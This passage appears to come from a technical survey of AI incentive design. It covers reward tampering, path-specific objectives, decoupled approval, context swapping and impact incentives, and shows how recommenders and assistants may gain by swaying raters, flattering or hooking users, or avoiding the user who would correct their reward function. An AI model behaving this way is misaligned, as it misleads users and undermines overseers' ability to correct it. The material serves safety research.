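Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the assistant solves the telescope case, but still favours the dull answer about comets over the lively one. The path-specific objective favours the lively answer because its quality as an answer scores higher, and the user's new hobby does not affect the score.

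The second kind of penalty can also lead to *offsetting*. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase keeps incurring a penalty, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back. A tutor could similarly teach a student something, collect the reward for the correct test answer, and then confuse the student until they know no more than they would have without the tutor. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare each state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action, which penalises each change once. The tutor would then have no reason to undo the lesson, but would still be penalised for teaching it.

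*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) explains that a strong enough penalty can stop an agent from acting at all when ordinary actions have large and unpredictable effects. Weakening the penalty until the agent acts can allow the harmful effects it was meant to prevent. An assistant may face this problem in conversation, since nearly anything it tells a person changes what they think next.

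Penalties do cover a risk that path-specific objectives leave out. A path-specific objective would score the lively answer just as highly if it made the user so obsessed with astronomy that they neglected their job.

Some designs combine the two approaches. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues reward a recommender for the engagement its items get under the user's actual preferences, plus the engagement the same items would have gotten under the user's initial preferences and under the preferences a random recommender would have produced. They include the random comparison partly because comparing only with initial preferences could lead a system to keep people's tastes static. Because the reward still depends on actual preferences, the recommender keeps some incentive to change them.

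They tested this on simulated users whose choices were more predictable under some tastes than others, which gave a recommender an incentive to push users towards the more predictable tastes. Reinforcement learning on engagement alone scored 7.49 for engagement but −0.08 when the researchers judged the same items by users' initial preferences. With the two extra terms, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score under initial preferences rose to 6.21. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, though it is about 30%. The rise in the score under initial preferences is less surprising, because the new objective rewarded it directly.

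The mixture still has the problem of choosing a baseline. In the two-answer example, with equal weights, A scores 1 from the actual rater, 1 from the initial neutral rater and 0.5 from a rater who has seen a random answer, for a total of 2.5. B scores 2, 0 and 1 from the same raters, for a total of 3, so training would still favour B, the persuasive answer.

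## Frozen, counterfactual and decoupled feedback as special cases

Several earlier designs also keep a system's influence on people out of its score. Farquhar and colleagues show that they can all be read as path-specific objectives, although their inventors did not use that term. Each design breaks the path action → human state → reward by replacing the person's actual state with another one. The designs differ in which state they use, and so in what they must assume.

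### Predicted clicks

In the simplest case, Everitt and colleagues redesign a content recommender to earn reward for predicted clicks, which removes the arrow from the user's influenced opinions to the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks by picking posts that suit the user. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, this is a fixed-state baseline, because the reward is calculated as if the user's opinions stayed the way the model learned them.

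The result depends on whose opinions the model learned, so its predictions must exclude the effect of earlier posts. Suppose a calm user clicks 3 times on an ordinary post and 2 times on an angry one, while a heated user clicks 1 and 6 times. If the training data come from feeds that had already heated half of the users, the model learns averages of 2 for ordinary posts and 4 for angry ones, and the recommender shows everyone angry posts. If the data come from calm users who saw each post on its own, the model learns 3 and 2, and the recommender shows ordinary posts. Neither recommender has an incentive to influence opinions. Showing posts one at a time doesn't help much if the test users have spent months on the old feed.

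### Two kinds of reward tampering

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can gain by interfering with how its reward is produced. *Reward function tampering* changes the function itself, by altering its code or influencing the feedback that trains it. *Input tampering* leaves the function alone and falsifies the information it receives. For example, a self-driving car might stop driving after finding a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived. An agent does neither if it exploits a mistake the reward function already contains, as when a frozen reward model gives the persuasive answer, B, a score of 2.

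Everitt and colleagues mostly have computer programs in mind, but the distinction also applies to people. A rater has standards for a good answer and beliefs about the answer being rated. Persuading the rater to care less about accuracy changes the function that turns answers into scores. An invented citation gives the rater false input but doesn't change their standards. In the two-answer example, B works through false input, since the rater still wants accurate answers and mistakes B for one. A joke that makes the rater generous changes the function, because the rater now gives the same answer a higher score on the same information.

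A remedy for one kind may not work for the other. If a designer freezes the rater's standards but the rater still reads and believes B, B still gets 2 points, so the designer has to replace the rater's belief as well.

For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, or on the agent's own beliefs. A reward function based on the whole history could in theory reward only one correct course of action, so false inputs would not increase the reward. But a designer who knew that course of action could program it directly.

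### Scoring the future with today's reward function

*Current-RF optimisation* ("RF" stands for reward function) is another fixed-state baseline, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. At each step, the agent predicts where its plans would lead and scores those outcomes with the reward function it has now. No arrow in the diagram runs from later versions of the function to this score, so the agent gains nothing directly by changing them.

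An indirect path can remain, because tomorrow's reward function determines tomorrow's actions, and those actions affect the outcomes that today's function scores. An agent that plans for this has a reason to keep its function unchanged. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, where the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, such an agent avoids the user who would correct it and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if today's function will guide all its later actions has no such reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the function and the agent collects diamonds.

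If the protected state is a user's preferences, an agent that plans ahead in this way could have a reason to stop the user from changing their mind. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They think having no incentive to change them is often better, because people should be able to change their preferences in response to good arguments.

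A designer can copy today's reward program and run it on any future outcome, but cannot copy today's human rater and ask the copy to judge next month's answers. The usual substitute is a reward model trained on the rater's past labels, but earlier answers may already have swayed the rater when they gave those labels.

### What the person would have said

Another way to protect the reward function is to let the agent keep learning it from people, but make what it learns independent of its actions. This kind of learning process is called *uninfluenceable*. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) explains that an agent able to push its own learning in a chosen direction may do so even when this is certain to lower its reward under every possible reward function.

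Suppose an assistant's work is worth 3 by a demanding user's standards and 10 by an undemanding user's. Flattery takes time and lowers both values by 1, but it makes the user undemanding. With a demanding user, the assistant scores 3 if it doesn't flatter and 9 if it does, although flattery makes its work worse by either standard.

A *counterfactual* reward function removes this gain. The designer chooses a safe policy, designed to influence the person as little as possible, and the agent predicts what reward function the person's feedback would have produced under that policy. It then scores its actual behaviour with that function. In the example, the safe policy doesn't flatter, so the user stays demanding and flattery lowers the score from 3 to 2. This is a policy baseline, and it needs a causal model good enough to predict feedback the person never gave.

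In one simulation from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, an agent learns its reward function by asking a parent, and the mother's answer is the correct one. A standard agent asks the father because he is closer, while a counterfactual agent learns to ask the mother. The standard agent appears to do better, but only when scored by the reward function it chose by asking the father.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent may still gain by acting on the person to make their actual feedback more informative about what they would have said. That is often useful, but it could also mean interrogating them. Everitt and colleagues also describe a related approach, *direct learning*, in which the reward depends on the person's true preferences and feedback is only evidence about them. The agent has the same incentive to seek information, and the approach also needs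 an accurate model of how people produce feedback. If that model assumes that raters judge well, B's high score will count as evidence that B is good.

A counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction if the person would not have made it under the safe policy. *Pitfalls* warns that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be open to influence by the agent. Designers therefore have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

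### Feedback on an action the system did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that doesn't require predicting what people would have said. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one, and asks a person how much they approve of the other. Training uses only this approval and gives the evaluated action no credit for later steps.

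Let $a$ be the action the agent takes, $k$ the action it asks about and $\delta(k)$ the person's true approval of $k$. Suppose that taking $a$ leads to a situation that adds an amount $c$ to whatever score the person gives. The average training update is then

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(k)].$$

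The right-hand side splits this way because $a$ and $k$ are independent. The last factor is always zero because the action probabilities sum to 1, so raising some must lower others by the same total. The added amount therefore has no effect on the average update.

Suppose an assistant can tidy a user's files, which deserves a score of 1, or play their favourite song, which deserves 0.5 but puts them in a mood that adds 1 to every score they give. If the user rates the action the assistant took, the song gets 1.5 and tidying gets 1. If the user instead rates a separately drawn action, the good mood is equally likely whichever action they are rating, so tidying still scores 0.5 higher on average.

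This works only if the influence adds the same amount to every score. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic, and that it fails for *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise their own scores in particular. B is such an action because a swayed rater scores B at 2 instead of 0 and A at 0 instead of 1.

Farquhar and colleagues classify the method as a policy baseline that uses the agent's own policy. So if the rater could judge a second answer without being swayed by it, training would favour B only when the model already gives B more than a third of the time, as in the two-answer example with the same baseline. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, which fits this threshold.

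Even that is optimistic for a language model. A user can judge a proposal to play a song without hearing the song, but has to read an answer to judge it. The answer can therefore directly sway the user who is rating it, and B gets its 2 points.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can tamper with it by moving a block.

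| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval without credit for later steps. An agent trained this way tampered only when its normal route took it near the blocks. Drawing a separate action to be scored reduced tampering to the rate of the agent with a secure reward, which moved the blocks only by accident. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would work with human judges.

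### Swapping users between learners

Krueger and colleagues address influence that increases a learner's reward at later steps. Their method, *context swapping*, trains several learners at once, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to another copy after each step. If a recommender makes its users easier to predict, a different learner serves those users next. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the state of the person a learner meets results from other learners' choices instead of its own.

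The method targets selection between whole models. Krueger and colleagues study population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. Even if each learner optimises only its immediate reward, this selection can favour learners whose actions raised their own later rewards. A company does something similar if it keeps the assistant with the highest ratings after several months.

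This can also happen without selection. In one test, cooperating lowers an agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its reward in the next round by 1, so an agent that ignores the future should never cooperate. Yet Q-learning, a standard algorithm, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs while giving no weight to future rewards. It estimates the value of each choice from the rewards it has seen, and it mostly cooperated in rounds that followed other cooperative rounds. The benefit from the earlier round therefore made cooperating look about as good as not cooperating. Similarly, an assistant that always flatters could seem to do well because it has already flattered most of the users it meets.

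Context swapping assumes that the copies do not influence each other, which fails if users of different versions talk to each other. There must also be more copies than steps between selections, so that no learner returns to its own users before the comparison. Farquhar and colleagues add that learners eventually do return, so the method weakens the incentive but does not remove it. The copies also drift over time. If every learner stirs up its users, each one inherits users who are already stirred up. The method worked in two simple tests but not in a simulated recommender.

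| Design | What no longer affects the score | What replaces it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted clicks | The user's opinions after seeing the posts | The opinions the click model learned | The model describes uninfluenced users |
| Current reward function | Later changes to the function | The function as it is now | The agent plans as if this function will guide its later actions |
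| Counterfactual reward function | Changes the agent causes in the person's feedback | The feedback expected under a safe policy | The causal model is accurate and the safe policy has little influence |
| Decoupled approval | An action's effect on its own rating | The state after a separately drawn action | Influence adds the same amount to every rating |
| Context swapping | A learner's earlier influence on its users | Users influenced by other learners | The copies do not influence each other |

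### When the protected state affects everything else

Everitt and colleagues' results about current and counterfactual reward functions assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Farquhar and colleagues make this assumption explicit for earlier designs by dividing the world into a protected state and everything else, and asking whether the protected state affects the rest. Privacy is plausible for a program that nobody else reads, but even then the assumption can fail, because an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

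People are not private in this sense, because what a user wants and believes affects what they ask next, whether they come back and what they tell their friends. Suppose training credits an assistant with the scores of all its replies, and every score uses the user's original standards. A plain first reply scores 1, and the user returns with one more question. A gripping first reply scores 0.8 but hooks the user, who returns with three more. Each later reply scores 1.

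| Calculation | Plain reply | Gripping reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original standards, actual return visits | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.8 + 3 = 3.8 |
| Original standards, return visits of a user who is not hooked | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 |

Freezing the standards does not remove the incentive to hook the user, because it leaves the path reply → user's state → return visits → later scores. The path-specific objective removes it by using the baseline state wherever the user's state matters, including in the prediction of return visits. To do this, the designer needs both a record of the user's original standards and a prediction of how the user would have behaved if the reply hadn't hooked them.

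Decoupled approval avoids this path because it gives a reply no credit for later scores. The person judging the reply must then consider its long-term effects, including those on themselves.

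## Influence that remains without an incentive

A system trained with the designs in the last two sections no longer gains by changing people, but the outputs that score best for other reasons may still change them a great deal.

A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), an online critique of the predicted-clicks design, describes a case where removing the incentive helps. A recommender chooses five posts, and each post ends with a link to the next. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who does becomes fond of pandas and clicks on every later panda post. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so a recommender rewarded for actual clicks shows pandas. If the recommender's score leaves out the change in taste, five panda posts score only 0.66 clicks,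 so it shows cats.

We can reverse this result by changing one number. If users click on a panda post 60% of the time before they grow fond of pandas, the predicted figure rises to 1.38 clicks. Panda posts are now the best choice based on the users' original tastes, and 60% of users end up hooked. The recommender has no incentive to hook them, because its score would be the same if their tastes never changed.

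### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues call a state *stable* if behaviour that isn't aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. They compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. Path-specific objectives stop a system from trying to manipulate a state, but they don't protect an unstable state from harm the system causes without trying.

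Farquhar and colleagues relate this to the difference between safety and security in computing. A safe system resists ordinary mistakes, while a secure one resists people who want to damage it. Making users type a command such as "Delete my_repo" before a program erases their work makes the program safer, because few people would type that by accident, but no more secure, because an attacker can type the same words. A secret password would improve both. A system with an incentive to influence someone is like the attacker, so removing the incentive is enough only where the remaining risk, from accidents, is already low.

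Designers can show that a state is unstable with one example of ordinary behaviour that harms it, but no number of harmless examples proves that a state is stable. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 conversations and finds no harmful change in any user. The true rate could still be 0.3%, since a test of that size would miss a problem that common about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million conversations would produce harmful changes in 3,000 people. The test also covers only the model as it was tested, and further training may change its behaviour.

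Stability is also hard to define. If a state is manipulable, some behaviour harms it, so it can be stable only against a limited range of behaviours, and someone has to decide which ones count as natural. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is an empirical matter and comes in degrees.

They think the assumption is reasonable for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for states that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. They suggest that most people can think critically while many sources try to influence them in different directions. This argument is weaker for someone who gets most of their information from one assistant or feed, because fewer influences compete.

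### A simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built to study context swapping. They ran the simulation 100 times with different random seeds. Each run had 20 copies of the environment, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and lasted 2,000 steps.

At each step, the simulation draws users at random, with more loyal types appearing more often. A small neural network chooses an article for each user, and the user clicks with a probability that depends on their current preferences. Each click gives the network a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more loyal. Whether or not users click, they become more interested in the kind of article they saw. The networks learn by gradient descent, and every 10 steps population-based training replaces the worst networks with copies of the best.

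Because this selection can reward influence on users, the researchers applied the path-specific objective to the score used for it. They treated preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate, and tried three baselines:

- The fixed-state baseline used the users' initial preferences.
- The policy baseline used the preferences that users would have developed if the recommender had chosen articles at random.
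- The state baseline assumed that each user's favourite kind of article becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

All three slowed the drift in preferences by a similar amount, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy was similar to that of ordinary training, the drift in loyalty hardly changed, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to training time.

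Context swapping looked better at first than later. Changing users at every step slowed the networks' learning, so they were initially less accurate and preferences drifted less. But it also kept the networks from fitting too closely to one set of users, which eventually made them more accurate. A more accurate recommender shows people their favourite topics more often, so preferences then drifted further.

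Preferences still drifted under every method, even when the recommender chose articles at random and learned nothing. A simpler invented case shows why. Suppose a user's interest is 60% in politics and 40% in cooking. Each post adds 0.01 to the interest in its topic, and we then rescale the two interests to total 100%. After 100 posts, the interest in politics is 80% if the recommender always shows the favourite topic and 55% if it splits posts evenly between the two. Neither recommender is designed to change the user's interests, but the one that always shows the favourite topic moves them four times as far.

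The simulation shows that selection between networks can add to the drift, and that a path-specific objective can remove some of the added drift. It can't show how much real users would change, because the researchers chose the rule by which exposure increases interest. Real people may get bored of a topic instead, in which case an accurate recommender would push their tastes in a different direction.

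It also can't show whether the remaining drift is harmful. The researchers measured the difference between starting and final preferences, which doesn't distinguish a new hobby from a new obsession. They offer no "oracle" return like the one in the barging example, because they do not know what change in users' preferences would be desirable.

### When good scores and changed people go together

In the simulation, every article changes the user. In other settings, only some outputs change people, and training may happen to favour those outputs. Armstrong and Gorman argue that this is likely when the protected state has *mutual information* with the other factors that determine the score. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one variable from another, and it is zero when they are independent.

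Suppose a system can give 100 answers to a question, and a path-specific objective scores each one as a neutral rater would. Fifty answers score 1 and the others score 0. Twenty of the 100 would leave a real reader with a false belief. Before training, the system picks among all 100 at random, so it misleads 20% of readers. After training, it picks at random among the 50 that score 1.

| Where the 20 misleading answers are | Misleading answers among the 50 that score 1 | Readers misled after training |
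|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 10 | 20% |
| Mostly among high-scoring answers | 18 | 36% |
| Mostly among low-scoring answers | 2 | 4% |

The system has no incentive to mislead in any of these cases, because the score always assumes a neutral rater. When the misleading answers are spread evenly, the score carries no information about which answers mislead, and training leaves the share of misled readers unchanged. In the other two cases the mutual information is the same, about 0.13 bits, but training nearly doubles the share of misled readers in one and cuts it by four fifths in the other. Positive mutual information therefore means that a systematic shift is possible, but its size doesn't determine whether the shift will help or harm people.

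For some kinds of content, there is reason to expect harmful influence even without an incentive. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user whose current outlook makes the most radicalising content the most interesting. Carey notes that persuasive videos may be ones a user would click on even before their preferences change. Farquhar and colleagues call such preference changes *incentivised side-effects*. They suggest studying them with path-specific agents, since any influence that remains in those agents must come from something other than an incentive to influence the user.

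The researchers who had proposed the predicted-clicks design replied to Armstrong and Gorman's post and largely agreed. They wrote that a variable without a control incentive may still change as a side effect of the agent pursuing its real objective, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They had added the word "instrumental" to the concept's name for this reason. The post's side replied that the problem is more dangerous than a side effect, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

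### A stand-in for the protected state

Armstrong and Gorman argue for this stronger claim by examining how a system learns its path-specific score. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and earns money from what the players buy afterwards. A new player who loses to a skilled opponent with an expensive weapon may wrongly conclude that the weapon was decisive, and buy it. To prevent this, the designers score each match by predicting what the player would buy if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed, with everything else equal.

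This works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy, expensive one that is no better. The player learns the same thing about fighting from both opponents, so only the ranking differs. Once the prediction uses the original ranking, the player buys the cheaper sword either way, and the system gains nothing by showing off the expensive one.

Now suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. A player who loses to a mace ranks maces higher and also learns how to use one. These two changes always occur together in the data, so it contains no players who have learned about maces but kept their original ranking. The system has to predict what such a player would buy.

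We can add prices to see what goes wrong. Let the sword cost 5 and the mace 20, and suppose players always buy the weapon they have just lost to. Let $R$ be 1 if the player now ranks the mace higher and $K$ be 1 if the player has learned how to use it. Every model of the form

$$\text{spending} = 5 + 15\,\big(wR + (1 - w)K\big)$$

fits the data perfectly, whatever the weight $w$, because $R$ and $K$ are always equal. The path-specific score sets $R$ to 0, so it predicts 5 for a match against the sword and $5 + 15(1 - w)$ for a match against the mace. Only $w = 1$ removes the advantage of the mace. A common training penalty that favours small weights would split the effect evenly between the two variables, giving $w = 0.5$ and a predicted 12.5 for the mace. The system would keep sending new players against the mace, although the designers had removed the incentive to change their rankings.

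More varied data may not solve the problem. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful a weapon is and buys the mace for its looks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 players who lose to the mace keep their original ranking, and 9 of them are such artists and the other buys a sword. The system then learns that players with an unchanged ranking spend 18.5 on average after such a match. Because of the nine artists, it chooses the mace when it applies this average to everyone.

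One commenter suggested resetting the player's knowledge as well as the ranking. In the formula, this makes both matches worth 5 and removes the problem. But the game could then gain nothing by teaching people to play, and other variables may still stand in for the ranking. Another commenter pointed out that each variable treated this way makes the system less able to earn money, and that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to reach the same result.

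The same difficulty arises with raters. An answer that persuades a rater usually also teaches them something, so a model trained on raters' scores may attribute the effect of the persuasion to the teaching.

### Impact incentives

An instrumental control incentive cannot describe any of these effects, because it exists only when the influence matters to the utility. Carey therefore defines a broader concept, the *impact incentive*, which covers influence whether it is a means to utility or a side effect. It compares optimal behaviour with a baseline policy $\pi'$ chosen by the modeller. A model has an incentive to impact $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

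$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(W_{\pi},\, W_{\pi'})\big] > c,$$

where $W_{\pi}$ is the value of $W$ under policy $\pi$, $\delta$ measures the distance between two values, and $c$ is a threshold above which a change counts.

With the frozen reward model, the optimal policy always gives the persuasive answer, B, instead of the accurate one, A, although there is no control incentive on the current reader's state. To test for an impact incentive, let the distance be 1 if a reader is swayed under one policy and neutral under the other, and 0 otherwise. Compared with a baseline that always gives A, the optimal policy changes every reader, so the average distance is 1 and there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1. If B could sway only 2% of readers, the average distance would be 0.02, and the test would find no impact incentive at a threshold of 0.05, even though those 2% would be as misled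 as before.

As with path-specific objectives, the result depends on the baseline. Compared with a policy that always gives B, the optimal policy does not change anyone. Like a control incentive, an impact incentive must be present under every optimal policy, so there is none if an equally good policy does not influence people.

A diagram admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if directed paths lead from the decision to $W$ and from the decision to some utility node. They can be separate paths. The proof of soundness has two cases:

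1. If no path leads from the decision to $W$, then $W$ has the same value under every policy, and the distance from the baseline is zero.
2. If no path leads from the decision to any utility node, every policy is optimal, including the baseline itself, whose distance from itself is zero.

To show completeness, Carey builds a model in which $W$ and the utility both equal the decision, which is either 0 or 1. The optimal decision is 1, so $W$ is 1, but $W$ would be 0 under a baseline that always chooses 0.

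Any variable that meets the criterion for a control incentive also meets this one, since a path from the decision through $W$ to utility contains both of the paths required. The reverse does not hold:

| Variable | Control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's state, live feedback | Admitted | Admitted |
| Current reader's state, frozen reward model | Ruled out | Admitted |
| User's preferences, path-specific objective | Ruled out | Admitted |
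| Past raters' state, frozen reward model | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The broader criterion therefore rules out much less. Any answer that someone reads can affect that person, and in training the answer also affects the score, so the diagram always admits an impact incentive on the reader. A designer can exclude this incentive only for people the answer cannot reach, and has to measure the effect on everyone else.

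The impact incentive has the advantage of depending less than the control incentive on how the modeller draws the objective. Carey discusses an example, which he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, in which a system learns to estimate the reward each action will bring, much as in the earlier actor-critic case. The diagram admits a control incentive on the next state of the world if it shows the actual reward as the utility, but not if it shows the system as maximising its own estimate. The physical system is the same in both cases, and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward. Both diagrams admit an impact incentive on that state.

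Measuring impact is difficult because nobody can observe the same person under two policies. Carey suggests comparing the distribution of $W$ under each policy instead, which requires only an experiment with two groups. This comparison can miss large changes. Suppose half of all users would be heated under the baseline, and the new policy would make the calm users heated and the heated users calm. Half of each experimental group would then be heated, even though the new policy changes every user.

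Carey also uses the concept to explain when to penalise a system for changing people and when to use a path-specific objective. A penalty on the distance from the baseline produces the smallest possible impact for a given level of expected utility, because any policy with the same utility and less impact would score higher. The penalty suits cases where designers know how the state should behave and want to prevent drift from any source. For example, they may want a recommender to resist political extremism promoted by content creators. A path-specific objective suits cases where only deliberate manipulation by the system is objectionable and users should be free to develop new interests.

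In the example with 100 answers, subtracting 0.5 from the score of every misleading answer would make the system choose only among the high-scoring answers that do not mislead. But someone would have to identify the misleading answers first. If raters could do that reliably, they could already have included the penalty in their scores.

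## What the analysis must know about the true causal structure

Every conclusion so far assumes that the diagram matches the true causal structure. If it does not, the criteria still give an answer, without any sign of the mistake. Some kinds of mistake do more damage than others.

### Extra arrows and missing arrows

If a modeller draws an arrow between two ordinary variables that have no causal link, the real functions still fit the diagram, because a function may ignore one of its inputs. The path criterion may then falsely indicate a control incentive, based on a path that does not exist in reality, but it cannot miss a real incentive.

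A missing arrow is more dangerous. In the two-answer example, suppose the modeller leaves out the arrow from the rater's state to the score. The diagram then has no directed path from the answer through the state to the score, so the criterion rules out a control incentive on the rater's state, whatever functions the model uses. But in the real system, with the persuasive answer, B, returning the rater to a neutral state lowers the score from 2 to 0.

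Leaving out the rater's state altogether would do less harm. The diagram would then be answer → score, which is correct but incomplete, and the analysis could not determine whether there is an incentive to influence the rater.

A modeller who is unsure about an arrow should therefore draw it, though extra arrows make the diagram less useful. If the modeller connects the answer to everything that comes after it, and all of that to the score, the criterion flags every variable and no longer helps the modeller decide what to change.

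This advice does not extend to information links, the arrows into a decision, because an extra one can hide a real incentive. The fitness app recommends a calorie intake from a step count because it cannot measure physical activity. Shaking the phone adds steps, so the recommendation responds to shaking. If the modeller wrongly draws an arrow from physical activity to the recommendation, the step count becomes nonrequisite, since it adds no useful information once the app observes physical activity. The minimal reduction then deletes the link from the step count to the recommendation, and the diagram wrongly rules out a response incentive on shaking the phone.

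### Two diagrams of one situation

In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues show why the arrows must be causal as well as consistent with the data. They compare two diagrams of a situation in which a variable $X$ affects the utility. The first has an arrow from $X$ to the utility, and the second lacks it. Both give the same joint probabilities for the decision, $X$ and the utility under any policy, but only the first shows the control incentive on $X$.

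The two-answer example works the same way, because A always leaves the rater neutral and B always leaves the rater swayed. The true score depends on both the answer and the rater's state, but a modeller could replace it with a function of the answer alone, giving A a 1 and B a 2, and still match every observation. Only scores from a neutral rater who reads B or a swayed rater who reads A would reveal the error, and neither case ever occurs.

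The policy that produced the data can make this worse. If a deployed model always gives A, its logs contain only ratings of 1 from neutral raters. An analyst cannot learn from those logs that B scores higher, let alone why.

Some variation among raters would help. Suppose B sways only 90% of its readers, and the other 10% give it a 0. The score for B then varies with the rater's state, which the diagram without the arrow cannot explain if the noise terms are independent. They may not be, since people who are hard to persuade may also be hard to please. The developer could test whether the state affects the score by warning a random half of the raters about B. If the warned raters stay neutral and give B a 0, the state does affect the score, provided the warning changes the score only by keeping them neutral. The developer can check this by asking warned raters to score A as well. If they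 give it less than 1, the warning has made them stricter in general.

The appendix has a second pair of diagrams in which one arrow points the wrong way. An invented case about feedback has the same structure. Suppose a user's mood determines how they phrase a message, and the assistant sees the message but not the mood. If the modeller draws the arrow from phrasing to mood, the probabilities stay the same, but the diagram no longer has a directed path from mood to the answer. It therefore rules out a response incentive on mood, although the assistant may be adapting to it.

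Older definitions of a causal influence diagram do not exclude these mistakes. Everitt and colleagues point out that these definitions require only that the arrows correctly show which variables the decision affects. Someone trained in decision analysis could follow them and still draw the diagram that leads to the wrong verdict. Value of information can be inferred without a causal model, because it depends only on what can be learned about one variable from another. Everitt and colleagues argue in their online introduction that most other incentives cannot.

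### Channels that designers forget

The result that a frozen reward model creates no control incentive on the current reader's state assumes that no path, direct or indirect, leads from that state to the predicted score. A long conversation can contain such a path. Suppose the reward model scores the whole transcript, including what the user writes, and has learned that users who say thank you tend to give high ratings. The first reply then affects the user's state, the state affects the user's next message, and that message affects the predicted score. The policy can therefore raise its score by making the user grateful, even though nobody rates anything during training and the reward model never changes.

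Staff who see results can also complete a causal path. Suppose engineers watch the number of user complaints and change the reward whenever it rises. An assistant that leaves users misled but satisfied causes few complaints, so the engineers leave its reward alone. This creates an incentive only if the assistant gets credit for later outcomes, for example when a company keeps the version that needed the fewest corrections.

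Users also talk to each other. Suppose a company assigns half of its users to version 1, which always answers A, and the other half to version 2. Version 2 gives a milder form of B that sways its readers but earns only 0.9. Version 1 should win, 1 to 0.9. But if users of version 2 convince 30% of the other group that A is wrong, those users give A a 0 and version 1 averages 0.7. The company then selects version 2 because it influenced version 1's raters. A diagram with separate users for each version would omit this influence.

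A diagram that is complete today may later become incomplete. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams cannot easily express relationships that change over time. An assistant that gains the ability to send reminders has a new way to affect its users, and a user who learns to recognise flattery may stop responding to it. The modeller can draw every arrow that might ever exist, which keeps the guarantee about control incentives but produces more false alarms.

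Other decision-makers raise a similar difficulty. The online introduction describes two ways to apply single-decision results to a longer interaction: treating a whole policy as one decision, or holding every decision but one fixed. The first works only with a single agent. The second assumes that the other decision-makers would not react, which is doubtful because the incentive definitions compare what happens under different circumstances. For example, if raters learn that an assistant can see who is gullible, they may discount its answers. Having more information could then lower the assistant's score, which cannot happen to an optimal agent when everyone else's behaviour is fixed.

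### How much follows from the design

Everitt and colleagues accept that the causal relationships must be known, but argue that this is less of a problem for incentive design than for causal modelling in general, because many of the relationships follow directly from how developers build the agent and its objective. We can test this argument by listing the arrows that must be absent for some of the earlier verdicts to hold.

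| Verdict | Arrow that must be absent | What keeps it absent |
|---|---|---|
| A program that checks maths creates no incentive to influence the user | User's state → reward | The checking program |
| A frozen reward model creates no incentive on the reader of a single reply | Reader's state → predicted score | The training code |
| One maths answer creates no incentive on lasting preferences | Answer → preferences | An assumption about psychology |
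| Context swapping removes the gain from influencing users | One group's state → another group's state | An assumption about who talks to whom |

The reply holds for the first two rows, where an engineer can inspect the code, but not for the last two, where the missing arrow lies inside a person or between people. Experiments can support the assumption that this arrow is absent but, as with stability, cannot prove it. Farquhar and colleagues also list discovering the graph among the obstacles to their method, because in real settings they find it unclear how to divide the world into variables at all.

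### Whose causal model counts

The diagram represents the designer's model of the world, but the system it describes may have its own model, which can differ from the designer's and from the true causal structure. Which of the three matters depends on how the system acquired its behavior.

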